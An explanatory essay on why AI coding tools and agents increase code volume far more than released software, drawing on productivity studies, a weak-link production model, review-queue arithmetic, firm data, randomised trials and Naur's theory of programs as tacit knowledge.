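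Their method, a matched event study, compares people before and after an event, in this case adopting a tool, with similar people who did not experience it. Developers often try a new tool when they are already busy, which can make the tool look more effective than it is. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had submitted a pull request on the same date or in the same week one year earlier and had made a similar number of commits in the weeks before. They went back a year because many developers now use AI without leaving a public trace. For each pair, they compared how far each developer's output had moved from its earlier average.

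The table gives the results for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents supervised live | Agents working alone | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
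| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

The totals add up estimates from different groups of developers, who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and agents in 2025. The 30% rise in releases is made up of 10% from autocomplete and 20% from supervised agents. Agents working alone add to the 180% rise in commits but not to the rise in releases, because they cannot publish a release. Comparing 180% with 30% therefore makes the loss between commits and releases look somewhat larger than it is.

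The figures for supervised agents are easier to interpret. Lines of code rose by 741%, commits by 109% and releases by 20%. Line count is a poor measure of work because agents tend to write wordier code than people. But wordiness does not inflate the number of commits or pull requests, which also rose far more than releases. The average number of lines per commit did not fall, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller commits.

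### From O-rings to weak links

Economists used this kind of explanation long before AI could write code. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, seals called O-rings, failed in the cold. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together. If each of ten tasks preserves 95% of the value, the product keeps about 60% of it, and perfecting one task raises that only to 63%. The model also doesn't allow a firm to replace one good worker with two mediocre ones.

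Kremer also considered work done in stages, where a late mistake ruins all the earlier work. A firm then does best to assign the late stages to its most reliable people. Rembrandt, for example, let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, but painted the face and hands himself. By the same logic, a software company with coding agents should assign its best developers to review and release.

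Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, applied similar reasoning to the linked stages of production across whole economies, which he compared to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Theories of weak links are more often about quantities than about mistakes, the subject of Kremer's model. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which an economy with unlimited output from every task but one could still produce only as much as that last task allowed. Demirer and colleagues apply this idea to the successive layers of a single production process.

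### How a gain shrinks from one layer to the next

In their model, two inputs determine the output of a layer: what comes up from the layer below, and the effort that people or AI tools put in at the layer itself. Suppose the lower layer produces more while the effort stays the same. The next layer's output then rises by a factor G, which the study calculates as follows:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

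- A is the factor by which the lower layer's output rises. If it doubles, A is 2.
- G is the factor by which the next layer's output rises. If G is 1.21, the next layer produces 21% more.
- θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next layer depends on the lower one. If θ is 0.5, a 1% rise in the lower layer adds about 0.5% to the next.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Below 1, each input limits what the other can add.
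- ρ (rho) is σ rewritten to keep the formula short.

The study estimates σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. It estimates θ at 0.75, but this example uses 0.5 to simplify the arithmetic. Suppose developers submit twice as many pull requests while reviewers put in the same effort. A^ρ is then 2^−3, or 0.125. The sum 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 is 0.5625, and raising it to the power of −1/3 gives 1.21. Doubling pull requests therefore raises output at the next layer by only 21%, so the pass-through, or share of the gain that reaches that layer, is 21%.

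If developers submit ten times as many pull requests, A^ρ is 0.001 and G is 1.26. As A grows further, A^ρ approaches zero, so G can never exceed 0.5 to the power of −1/3, which also rounds to 1.26. No increase in pull requests can therefore raise the amount of finished software by more than 26%.

The table shows how much the result depends on σ. The middle column uses 0.5, a value Jones has used for the whole economy.

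| Lower layer's output | Gain at next layer, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 21% | 33% | 41% |
| Rises tenfold | 26% | 82% | 216% |
| Rises without limit | 26% | 100% | No limit |

If effort at the next layer doubles along with the pull requests, output doubles too, whatever the value of σ.

### What to improve once coding is fast

Faster coding makes improvements to the later steps more valuable. Suppose the invoicing company's agents already produce ten times as much code as its developers once did, with σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.5 as before. Buying agents that produce a hundred times as much would raise output at the next layer by less than 0.1%. Increasing the effort at that layer by 20% would instead raise output by 20%, from 26% to 51% above the original level. Before the company had agents, the same increase in effort would have added only 8%.

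In the model, effort means what people and tools accomplish at a layer, not the hours they spend. A company can increase it by hiring reviewers or by redesigning the work so reviewers can concentrate on risky changes. A retrofit leaves the later steps unchanged, so its gain stays below the ceiling.

A tool's effect on releases also depends on where in the sequence it helps. With the study's estimates of 0.25 and 0.75 at every layer, doubling the lines of code raises releases by 8%, because the gain has to pass through five more layers. Doubling pull requests raises releases by 25%, because only two layers remain.

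By the same estimates, the 228% more code that developers wrote with autocomplete should raise releases by about 9%, and even unlimited code should raise them by only about that much. Yet supervised agents raised releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute such differences to agents also helping at higher layers. Better models can therefore still increase releases, but mainly by making the later steps easier or taking them over. If agents could do all of those steps without human effort, the ceiling would disappear. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents are ready to replace human reviewers.

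Demirer, interviewed by Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, blamed the smaller rise in finished software on workflows that companies designed before AI. He recommended smaller teams, which spend less time coordinating, and more people to merge, release and maintain software.

The working paper *Workflows and Automation* gives another reason partial automation can add less than expected. People often learn one task by doing a related one, so they may keep doing work that a machine could do in order to stay good at the rest. A developer, for example, might still write some code by hand to be able to judge the agent's code. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks therefore adds little, while automating the remaining ones adds more.

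### How well the data support the model

The model's most obvious simplification, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, is that it holds effort on later stages fixed. Developers who write code faster can spend the time they save on reviewing and releasing it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds a model around this response, in which workers do the remaining tasks better because they have more time for them.

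This objection does not affect the measured 20% rise in releases, because developers in the study were free to move their time between steps and the figure includes the effect of any such shift. But if they put more effort into later steps and releases still rose so little, the true value of σ is below 0.25.

The example could also overstate the gain. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that faster coding uses up the attention needed for later steps, because people have more to inspect and more plausible-looking errors to catch. If a tenfold rise in code reduced effective effort at the next layer by 20%, the 26% gain would shrink to less than 1%.

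The estimate of σ has a more serious weakness. The researchers calculated it from the results for autocomplete alone, because that tool helps only with writing code. But developers showed a similar pattern after adopting Docker, a tool with no AI that packages a program with everything it needs to run. They changed 183% more lines, made 23% more commits and worked on projects with 12% more releases. The figures for autocomplete were 228%, 36% and 10%. Part of the autocomplete pattern may therefore come from busy developers adopting new tools, or from the way the study measures each layer. The value of 0.25 is better treated as an illustration than a measurement, and the researchers call the exercise suggestive.

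The comparison with Docker is a check for self-selection, since people who choose to adopt a tool may have been about to do more work anyway. Supervised agents easily pass this check for commits, which rose by 109% with agents and 23% with Docker. Releases rose by 20% with agents and 12% with Docker, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If Docker's effect came entirely from self-selection, and the same bias applied to agents, agents would have raised commits by about 86% and releases by only about 8%. Self-selection may have inflated both figures, but it does not explain why releases rose so much less than commits.

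Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign the tool at random. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, cites three trials covering 4,867 developers in total, in which those with AI assistance completed 26% more tasks. That is reasonably close to the 36% rise in commits with autocomplete, the kind of tool the trials tested, but it doesn't confirm the much larger estimates for agents.

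The percentages also give every developer equal weight, and less active developers gained more. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%.

Equal weighting also complicates the comparison between layers. The researchers could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers whose projects had published one shortly before adoption, about 14,000 of the 121,000 cases in the analysis of supervised agents. These developers may be unusually active, and commits rose less than average among unusually active developers. This could explain some of the gap between 109% and 20%, but probably not all of it, because the gains also shrank from layer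 to layer among developers with similar levels of activity.

Most of the data come from public projects. Demirer and colleagues compared their public traces with GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that the traces identified only 24% of the people who used agents working alone. The others used them only on private code. Among the people they did identify, 73% of use was public, so the study probably describes those developers well. It is much less informative about employees who work only on their company's private code, and Chen and Stratton's data on firms are better suited to studying them.

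A count of releases is also a crude measure of finished software. For each week, the study counts how many of the projects a developer had worked on in the past twelve weeks published at least one release, regardless of how many features the release added. If the invoicing company kept its quarterly schedule but put five features into each release instead of two, the count would not change.

The count of releases can also overstate the gain, because a developer who contributes to more projects gets credit for more releases even if no project publishes more often. Supervised agents raised the number of projects by 26%, which could account for most or all of the 20% rise in releases. But that rise built up gradually after adoption, so it might be larger in a longer study.

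### More apps but no more use

Whether people use the extra software is a better test of its value. Demirer and colleagues counted the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps in several online stores received in their first three months. They left out large platform companies such as Apple and Google, whose apps often come preinstalled.

| Store | New apps per month | Total early use of new apps |
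|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | From 30,000–50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026 | Roughly stable |
| Google Play | From 42,000 in January 2025, after years of decline, to about 60,000 in 2026 | Roughly stable |
| Chrome Web Store | From about 5,000 in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2026 | Falling, as it was before |

A fourth store, SourceForge, which mainly offers desktop software, had no such increase in new programs. The growth at Apple began in 2025 and sped up in 2026, and this timing suggests that agents contributed to it. The evidence is weaker for Chrome extensions, whose numbers began to rise in 2024, before agents were widely used. The store data also have no comparison group, unlike the study of individual developers.

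A larger share of new apps attracted few users. During 2025 the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The researchers conclude that the additional apps have not benefited users much, either as hits or as niche products that suit some people better than what they used before.

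That conclusion is too strong for the niche products. If the number of new Apple apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users could be switching to apps that suit them better without spending more time on apps overall.

Still, the figures give little sign that large numbers of people are benefiting from the new apps. The apps may be worse on average, because people can now publish projects that were not worth the effort before. Developers also need time to test and improve an app until people want it. Or the apps may be as good as earlier ones but compete for users' limited attention, in which case the bottleneck is search results and recommendations rather than developers. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart, and they had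 barely a year of data from after agents came into wide use. The store figures also leave out improvements to existing apps and the software that companies write for their own use.

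## AI agents inside existing review and release procedures

Companies put code changes through planning, review and release procedures that managers designed for human authors. In Atlassian's *The Agentic Pivot* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 software professionals, 74% reported faster code generation, but the work before and after coding had changed little. Most of their companies have so far added AI to existing procedures without redesigning them.

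### What the procedures assume about authors

Pull request review relies on the author understanding the change. If a reviewer asks why the invoicing program loads every invoice at once, a developer who only skimmed an agent's work may have to ask the agent, and the reviewer then has to judge an explanation that no colleague has thought through. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Reviewers there complained of poor "author stewardship", roughly the care authors take with what they submit.

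Among 322 developers who answered questions about how reviewing had changed, 44% said authors now discussed design with them less before writing the code, and 20% disagreed. Interviewees explained that an agent can build a design so quickly that people simply try it out. Objections to the design then come up during review. In the survey, 56% also said they spent more effort checking that a pull request addressed the right problem. Only about 9% of the people invited to the survey took part, and annoyed reviewers may have been more likely to reply.

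In planning meetings, product managers rank customers' requests because developers can build only a few of them. The ranking also keeps weak ideas from reaching reviewers. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, quotes Harjot Gill, head of the AI review company CodeRabbit, who thinks this filter has gone and "review is the only gate left". Gill has a commercial interest in this claim, but his reasoning is sound. If anyone can turn an idea into code in an afternoon, someone has to reject the bad ideas later, when rejecting them takes more work.

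Schedules can also hide the extra load. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering. One said his team still planned in two-week blocks, but a task with the same size estimate was now "a lot bigger". A manager who reads only the estimates would not see that the team has far more code to review.

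### How a review queue grows

Suppose the invoicing company's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day, and changes arrive at random. The average time from submission to approval, in days, is then

1 / (10 − changes arriving per day)

Increasing the number of changes by one eighth, from eight to nine a day, doubles the average time each change takes, from half a day to a full day.

| Changes per day | Average time to approval | Average number waiting or under review |
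|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Reviewers who can handle an average of ten changes a day can keep up as long as fewer than ten arrive on average. But changes come in bunches, and some take much longer to review than others, so a busy morning can leave a backlog. Reviewers clear it with their spare capacity, which is two changes a day when eight arrive and only one when nine arrive.

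Agents can also reduce a team's review capacity if their changes are harder to judge. Suppose a team can review 10 changes a day and receives nine, and each change takes an average of one day to get through review. If each review takes 5% longer, the team can handle only about 9.5 changes a day, and the average time rises to nearly two days. Small improvements also have a large effect. Raising the capacity from 10 to 11 cuts the average time from a day to half a day.

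The formula treats the reviewers as a single server that takes changes in order, and assumes that review times vary as randomly as the arrivals. Real reviewers can review urgent changes first. They can also hurry when the queue grows, which keeps it short but means they check less.

### Firms before and after adopting agents

Chen and Stratton have the most detailed data on what happens to real queues. The data come from Jellyfish, which analyses the work of engineering teams for their managers. It combines coding activity on GitHub with calendars, records of AI use and entries in Jira, a widely used issue tracker. Firms mark a Jira issue as resolved once the code is in use, so resolved issues measure finished software better than pull requests do.

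Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, a method that relies on firms adopting agents at different times. If one firm adopts them in March and another in September, the second firm's results until September provide an estimate of what would have happened at the first without agents. If pull requests rise by 30% at the first firm and by 10% at the second during that period, the estimated effect of agents is 20 percentage points. The published estimates combine many such comparisons.

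Comparing early and late adopters works only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends largely on how long a firm spends on legal approval, security checks and trials, which need not be related to its growth. That is plausible, but managers who hurry an AI tool through approval may be changing other things at the firm at the same time.

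A firm can also count as an adopter while many of its developers ignore the tool. Chen and Stratton, in an earlier analysis of AI assistants, dated adoption from a firm's first use of a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, another coding tool. Estimates for whole firms should therefore be lower than estimates for individual users, such as those of Demirer and colleagues.

The study's results have changed as its data have grown. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the figures from a version dated 14 November. *Produktivität mit KI* (Software Architektur im Stream, 2026), a German podcast episode, gives the same numbers of firms and developers. The table compares the effects of agents in the 14 November version with those in the 4 August version.

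| Measure | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |

In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues. Their November estimate is just above that limit, so the August result is no longer good evidence that agents leave a firm's output unchanged. The estimate may have risen because agents improved between March and August, because firms learned to use them better, or because the sample changed. The November result is also uncertain, because its significance is borderline and the effect could be largely due to chance.

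Taken at face value, the November figures mean that the percentage rise in resolved issues (13.7%) was 38% as large as the rise in pull requests (35.7%). In the model of Demirer and colleagues, with its elasticity of 0.25, 35.7% more pull requests would lead to about 15% more releases, which is close to the observed rise in resolved issues. The match may be a coincidence, since the model assumes that effort at later stages stays fixed and these firms increased it.

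Counting issues would understate the gain if firms now put more work into each one. For the August version, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. They also found no significant change in employment. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff. For engineers, they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a noticeable cut in engineering jobs remains possible.

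In the November version, coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. Given the rise in pull requests, these changes imply about 76% more pull requests per hour of coding but only about 6% more review labour per pull request. Yet reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. People still did most of the reviewing, but 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI for review, so AI tools may have written some of the extra comments.

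Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the active review then took 58.5% longer. The "active" period probably includes a good deal of waiting, since review labour would have more than doubled if reviewers had spent 58.5% more hours on each of 35.7% more pull requests. Much of the added time may have been spent waiting for authors to answer comments or for reviewers to return to a change they had already read.

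Under the queue formula, a team that can review 10 changes a day and receives five would see the time to approval rise by about 56% if it received 35.7% more changes. A team with the same capacity that began with eight would receive nearly 11 a day, and its backlog would keep growing. The firms as a whole did not fall behind in this way, either because their reviewers had time to spare or because developers moved from coding to review.

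### METR's trials of single tasks

Chen and Stratton could not assign agents to firms at random. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a smaller randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects, and the trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers used tools from February to June 2025, so the result is no guide to current agents.

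METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

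Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take one hour each, so AI saves 26% of the total time. If the developer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took, because they worked on other things while an agent ran. Even without these problems, METR's trials would measure only the developer's time on a task, so a large speed-up in a trial would be compatible with the small rise in resolved issues that Chen and Stratton found.

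### Work that AI exposed and work it created

Lyu and colleagues distinguish between work that AI "unmasked" and work that it created, and developers who say the bottleneck has moved from coding to other work can mean either. Gathering requirements, coordinating with other teams and deploying software took time before agents existed, but people noticed it less while coding took so long. "Writing code isn't the slow bit, it never was," one interviewee said. Checking code that no person wrote is mostly new work.

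Suppose a feature used to take ten days, including three days of coding. An agent cuts the coding to one day, so the feature takes eight. The other work still takes seven days, but its share of the total has risen from 70% to 88%. If developers then need an extra day to check the agent's code, the feature takes nine days, and half of the saving is lost. When staff complain that everything except coding now takes up their time, a manager can easily confuse the rise in share with an actual increase in work.

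Exposed work usually depends on how many features a company builds and how many teams have to agree on them. Created work grows with the amount of code agents write, so a company can reduce it by having agents write less or by making their code easier to check.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said agents had sped up their coding, and none reported a slowdown. Lyu and colleagues then surveyed 80 other people who build such agents, and 71% to 95% agreed with each of five changes in working practice drawn from the interviews. However, 15 of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, and people who build agents for a living are probably better at using them than most developers.

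A broader survey had similar findings about review. LeadDev, a publisher and events company for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe for its AI Code Review Report 2026, which CodeRabbit sponsored. Kerner reports that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said developers now opened at least 25% more pull requests, and 67% said pull requests had become larger. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%.

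CodeRabbit profits if companies believe they have a review problem, and other vendors have similar interests. Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026) draws on an earlier survey of 500 engineering leaders by LeadDev in partnership with Harness, which sells software release tools. Only 29% of those leaders said their teams spent more time on review than before. Kerner also cites a survey by the outsourcing company BairesDev in which 67% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. Leaders may underestimate the work their developers do, and the BairesDev figure covers only AI-generated code, which most teams had less of a year earlier.

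The timing of complaints about a bottleneck in review is easier to establish than their scale. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, writes that engineering directors began talking about the bottleneck in January 2026. By then, agents at most companies were writing more and better code.

AI review tools have not clearly helped developers keep up with the number of pull requests. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not. This could mean that the tools save little time, or that the most overloaded reviewers are the ones who use them. The same developers did report that AI review improved quality and speed.

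### Faster releases and more failures

Reviewers can approve a change that later fails, so time to approval has to be weighed against what happens after release. DORA, a research programme at Google, regularly surveys software professionals about throughput, meaning how quickly and how often teams deliver changes, and instability, meaning how often those changes fail or need urgent repair.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput, after finding the opposite a year earlier. Greater use was still associated with more instability. DORA suggests that teams have adapted for speed while the systems that should catch errors have not kept up. According to DORA, as quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI "will report" more instability.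 The finding is therefore based on what people say about their teams, and it does not prove that AI caused the instability.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) summarises a later DORA report on the return on investment in AI. In the report's model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. Companies also release more changes, so the number of failures rises proportionally more than the failure rate. If a company goes from 100 changes a month to 136, failures rise from five to about eight, or by more than 60%.

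7ynk3r also cites the report as finding that incidents per pull request rose by 242% and incidents per month by nearly 60%. Both could be true of the same company only if its number of pull requests had roughly halved, but every other source reports an increase. The two figures may be medians across different sets of companies. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 242% figure is not a safe basis for any conclusion.

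Average throughput can also rise when only a few teams benefit. In *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, Powell and Schmitt (2026) analysed more than 28 million automated runs that test and release software. They work for CircleCI, which sells the system that performs such runs. Average throughput rose by 59%, but almost all of the increase came from the top teams. Many other teams wrote more code without getting more of it to customers.

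### When slow review is worth the wait

Changes take 56% longer to get approval. Woodruff, a software developer and writer, thinks this is because reviewers are catching faults and sending the code back, though a manager might conclude that they are wasting time. Firms receive more changes, and worse ones according to Chen and Stratton's model, yet bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams would end up approving agents' code without reading it properly, but he withdrew the claim after reading the November version.

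The additional comments support Woodruff, as does the August version's finding that a larger share of changes needed revision. But much of the added time is spent waiting for a reviewer, which doesn't make a change any safer. The gap between pull requests and resolved issues is also weaker evidence than he suggests, because developers may be splitting issues into more pull requests than before or submitting improvements unrelated to any issue.

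Steady bug reports also don't show that the software is as reliable as before, because users may take months to find a fault, and one report can describe a misplaced button or a day without service. Chen and Stratton had no data on outages, but one engineer they interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for an analysis of their engineering are probably more disciplined than most.

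Other companies may be checking less. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, relays data from the analytics company Faros in which the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3% and bugs per developer rose by 54%. Hyrax attributes the unreviewed merges to reviewers falling behind, since no company had changed its policy. The rise in bugs conflicts with Chen and Stratton's result. Chen and Stratton compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted agents, so their estimate is the better guide to what agents caused, but review may still have broken down at some firms.

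Surveys also suggest that people can approve code with very little scrutiny. In the LeadDev survey that CodeRabbit sponsored, 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Newman and colleagues heard of tired reviewers who read superficially or skipped reviews. A company could shorten its review queue by encouraging this, and its time to approval would look as good as if it had made reviewing easier.

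O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* recommends making review more rigorous instead of faster, because AI-generated code tends to look tidy even where it has faults. Newman and colleagues note that Debian, which maintains a free operating system, and the security organisation OWASP require human review of all pull requests. However, Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that a developer working alone on a program with no users has a different problem from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application.

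The stakes also differ within one company. A developer at the invoicing company can correct a mislabeled button in minutes, but a tax miscalculation may lead thousands of clients to send out wrong invoices. When changes to the label and the tax calculation wait in the same review queue, the label change delays the tax change and leaves reviewers less attention for it.

Suppose four of the nine changes that arrive each day carry so little risk that automated tests are enough. Reviewers then receive five a day, and the average time to approval falls from one day to 0.2 days. If they used some of the time saved to review more thoroughly, and spent 50% longer on each change, approval would still take only 0.6 days on average.

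Choosing which four changes to let through is difficult. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny, and only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. Hiring more reviewers would not quickly supply that context, since people who already knew the code did most of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data.

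## Knowledge that developers hold but do not write down

Much of the context that reviewers need is not written down in any file. For example, a developer at the invoicing company may remember that customers hated an earlier export, or sense that a change does not fit the rest of the program.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi explained why people often cannot put a skill into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that a cyclist keeps her balance through many small movements, but she attends to the ride and may have a wrong idea of the movements, or none. He called knowledge tacit when a person relies on details without attending to them. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a book, but must learn to recognise a disease at the bedside. Some tacit knowledge can become explicit, because researchers can identify parts of a skilled movement, but learners still have to find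 the knack of combining them.

Unwritten knowledge in software also includes plain facts, for example that the finance department copies a payroll table every Friday. A colleague can learn such a fact by asking the right person, but learning a tacit skill takes practice.

### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that this knowledge was the main product of programming and that documents were secondary. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he called this knowledge the programmers' "theory" of the program, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of something in this sense can do it, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know what each part corresponds to in the outside world, why it is built as it is, and how to change the program to meet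 a new demand.

His argument has four steps:

1. Programs have to change, because the world around them changes and people who use them think of improvements.
2. Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all work, but only some of these fit the program's design. The others leave patches that make later changes harder.
3. To choose well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does.
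4. Nobody can reduce that resemblance to written rules, any more than the resemblance between two faces or two tunes.

If all four hold, a team cannot hand over a program by handing over text.

Naur's main example is a compiler that a new group of programmers had to extend to a slightly larger language. Its original developers gave them the annotated code, long written design discussions and personal advice. In several major cases, the new group still proposed patches that did not use features the documents discussed at length and that would have ruined the design. The original developers saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without such advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

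The example supports the second and third steps better than the fourth. The documents described the features, so the new group's problem was applying what was already written down. The group may have been short of time, or the documents may have been hard to use. An agent can reread all the documents before every change, which few people would do.

The comparison with faces is also weaker now, because computers have learned to recognise faces from examples without anyone writing down the rules. Agents may similarly have learned a good general sense of program design from the code of millions of projects, but they have far fewer examples of what suits one program and the people who use it.

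### When a team leaves

Suppose all the invoicing company's developers leave, and newcomers inherit the code and every document. The program still runs, but Naur would call it dead because nobody can respond intelligently when customers ask for a change. It revives only when a new team has rebuilt the theory. The table lists three things the newcomers would have to find out.

| What the newcomers find | What the old team knew | Where the newcomers could look or ask |
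|---|---|---|
| A convoluted module that rounds tax amounts | Three attempts to tidy it up produced wrong invoices | Old code changes and bug reports |
| An export that takes eight seconds | Accountants run it once a month and don't mind, but would not accept that delay when searching | Customers |
| A table of customer numbers | The payments team plans to replace the numbers next spring | The payments team |

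Each of these facts fits in a sentence, and a newcomer could piece together the first from old records. Writing such facts down in one place need not take long. If the old team knew 2,000 of them and each took ten minutes to record, one person could finish in about two months.

Remembering these facts is harder. A developer will recall the three failed attempts when someone proposes a fourth, but probably not when a manager asks her to list everything she knows. The facts also go out of date, for example when the payments team postpones its plan. And newcomers who had all 2,000 sentences would still have to judge which ones matter for a given change.

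### What reviewers know about the code

Firms seem to value this knowledge when they choose reviewers. Woodruff reports that in the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. He concludes that a firm's review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of its system.

The 82.8% figure does not show that reviewers unfamiliar with the code do worse work. It is also hard to judge how high the figure is without knowing what share to expect if firms picked reviewers at random. Woodruff gives that share as 17.2%, but the two numbers add up to exactly 100%, so 17.2% may simply be the share of reviews by people new to the code. In a team of five who all know the whole program, random choice would give 100%.

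Developers who know the existing code may not understand what an agent adds to it. Kerner reports that in the LeadDev survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Only 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

When standards are unwritten, reviewers rely on their own habits. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) calls review "subjective work presented with the illusion of objectivity". Cate, a former engineering manager, used Anthropic's Claude to try to recover one team's standards from its GitHub record. The goal was to build an automatic check that a change must pass before its author may ask a person to review it. Cate deliberately chose a project familiar enough to supply the context,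 so the attempt still relied on some unwritten knowledge.

*The End of Code Review* takes the opposite view, that people reading a change on a screen are badly placed to catch an agent's errors. That may be right for errors visible in the code. But a reviewing agent with the same files as the coding agent lacks the same facts about customers and other teams. A company that stops using human reviewers has to supply those facts in some other way.

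### How often developers correct agents

Records of real sessions show how much developers still intervene in agents' work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that logs each conversation with an agent and links it to the resulting commits. The researchers replayed the agents' edits in order and traced which lines reached a commit.

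The share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April 2026, to 59.4% by September. Agents probably improved, but the sample also more than tripled and included a wider range of agents. Developers deleted about 30% of the agents' lines before committing. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 had not reappeared in any form.

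Developers did not intervene less often even as more code survived. They corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent's work in 44% of turns in the April data, according to Bhati, and after 50.2% of prompts in the September data. The September figure covers only Claude Code, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Either missing knowledge or ordinary mistakes would produce this pattern. In one example from the study, a developer points out an available data field that the agent had overlooked. The study's "corrections" category combines cases where a developer supplies missing information with cases where the developer redirects the approach.

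The timing of interruptions is more suggestive. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent had just finished a plan and was about to carry it out, a step that made up only 0.1% of its actions. Some of these interruptions are routine, because the agent submits its plan for approval at that point. But reading a plan may also remind developers of constraints they had not thought to mention.

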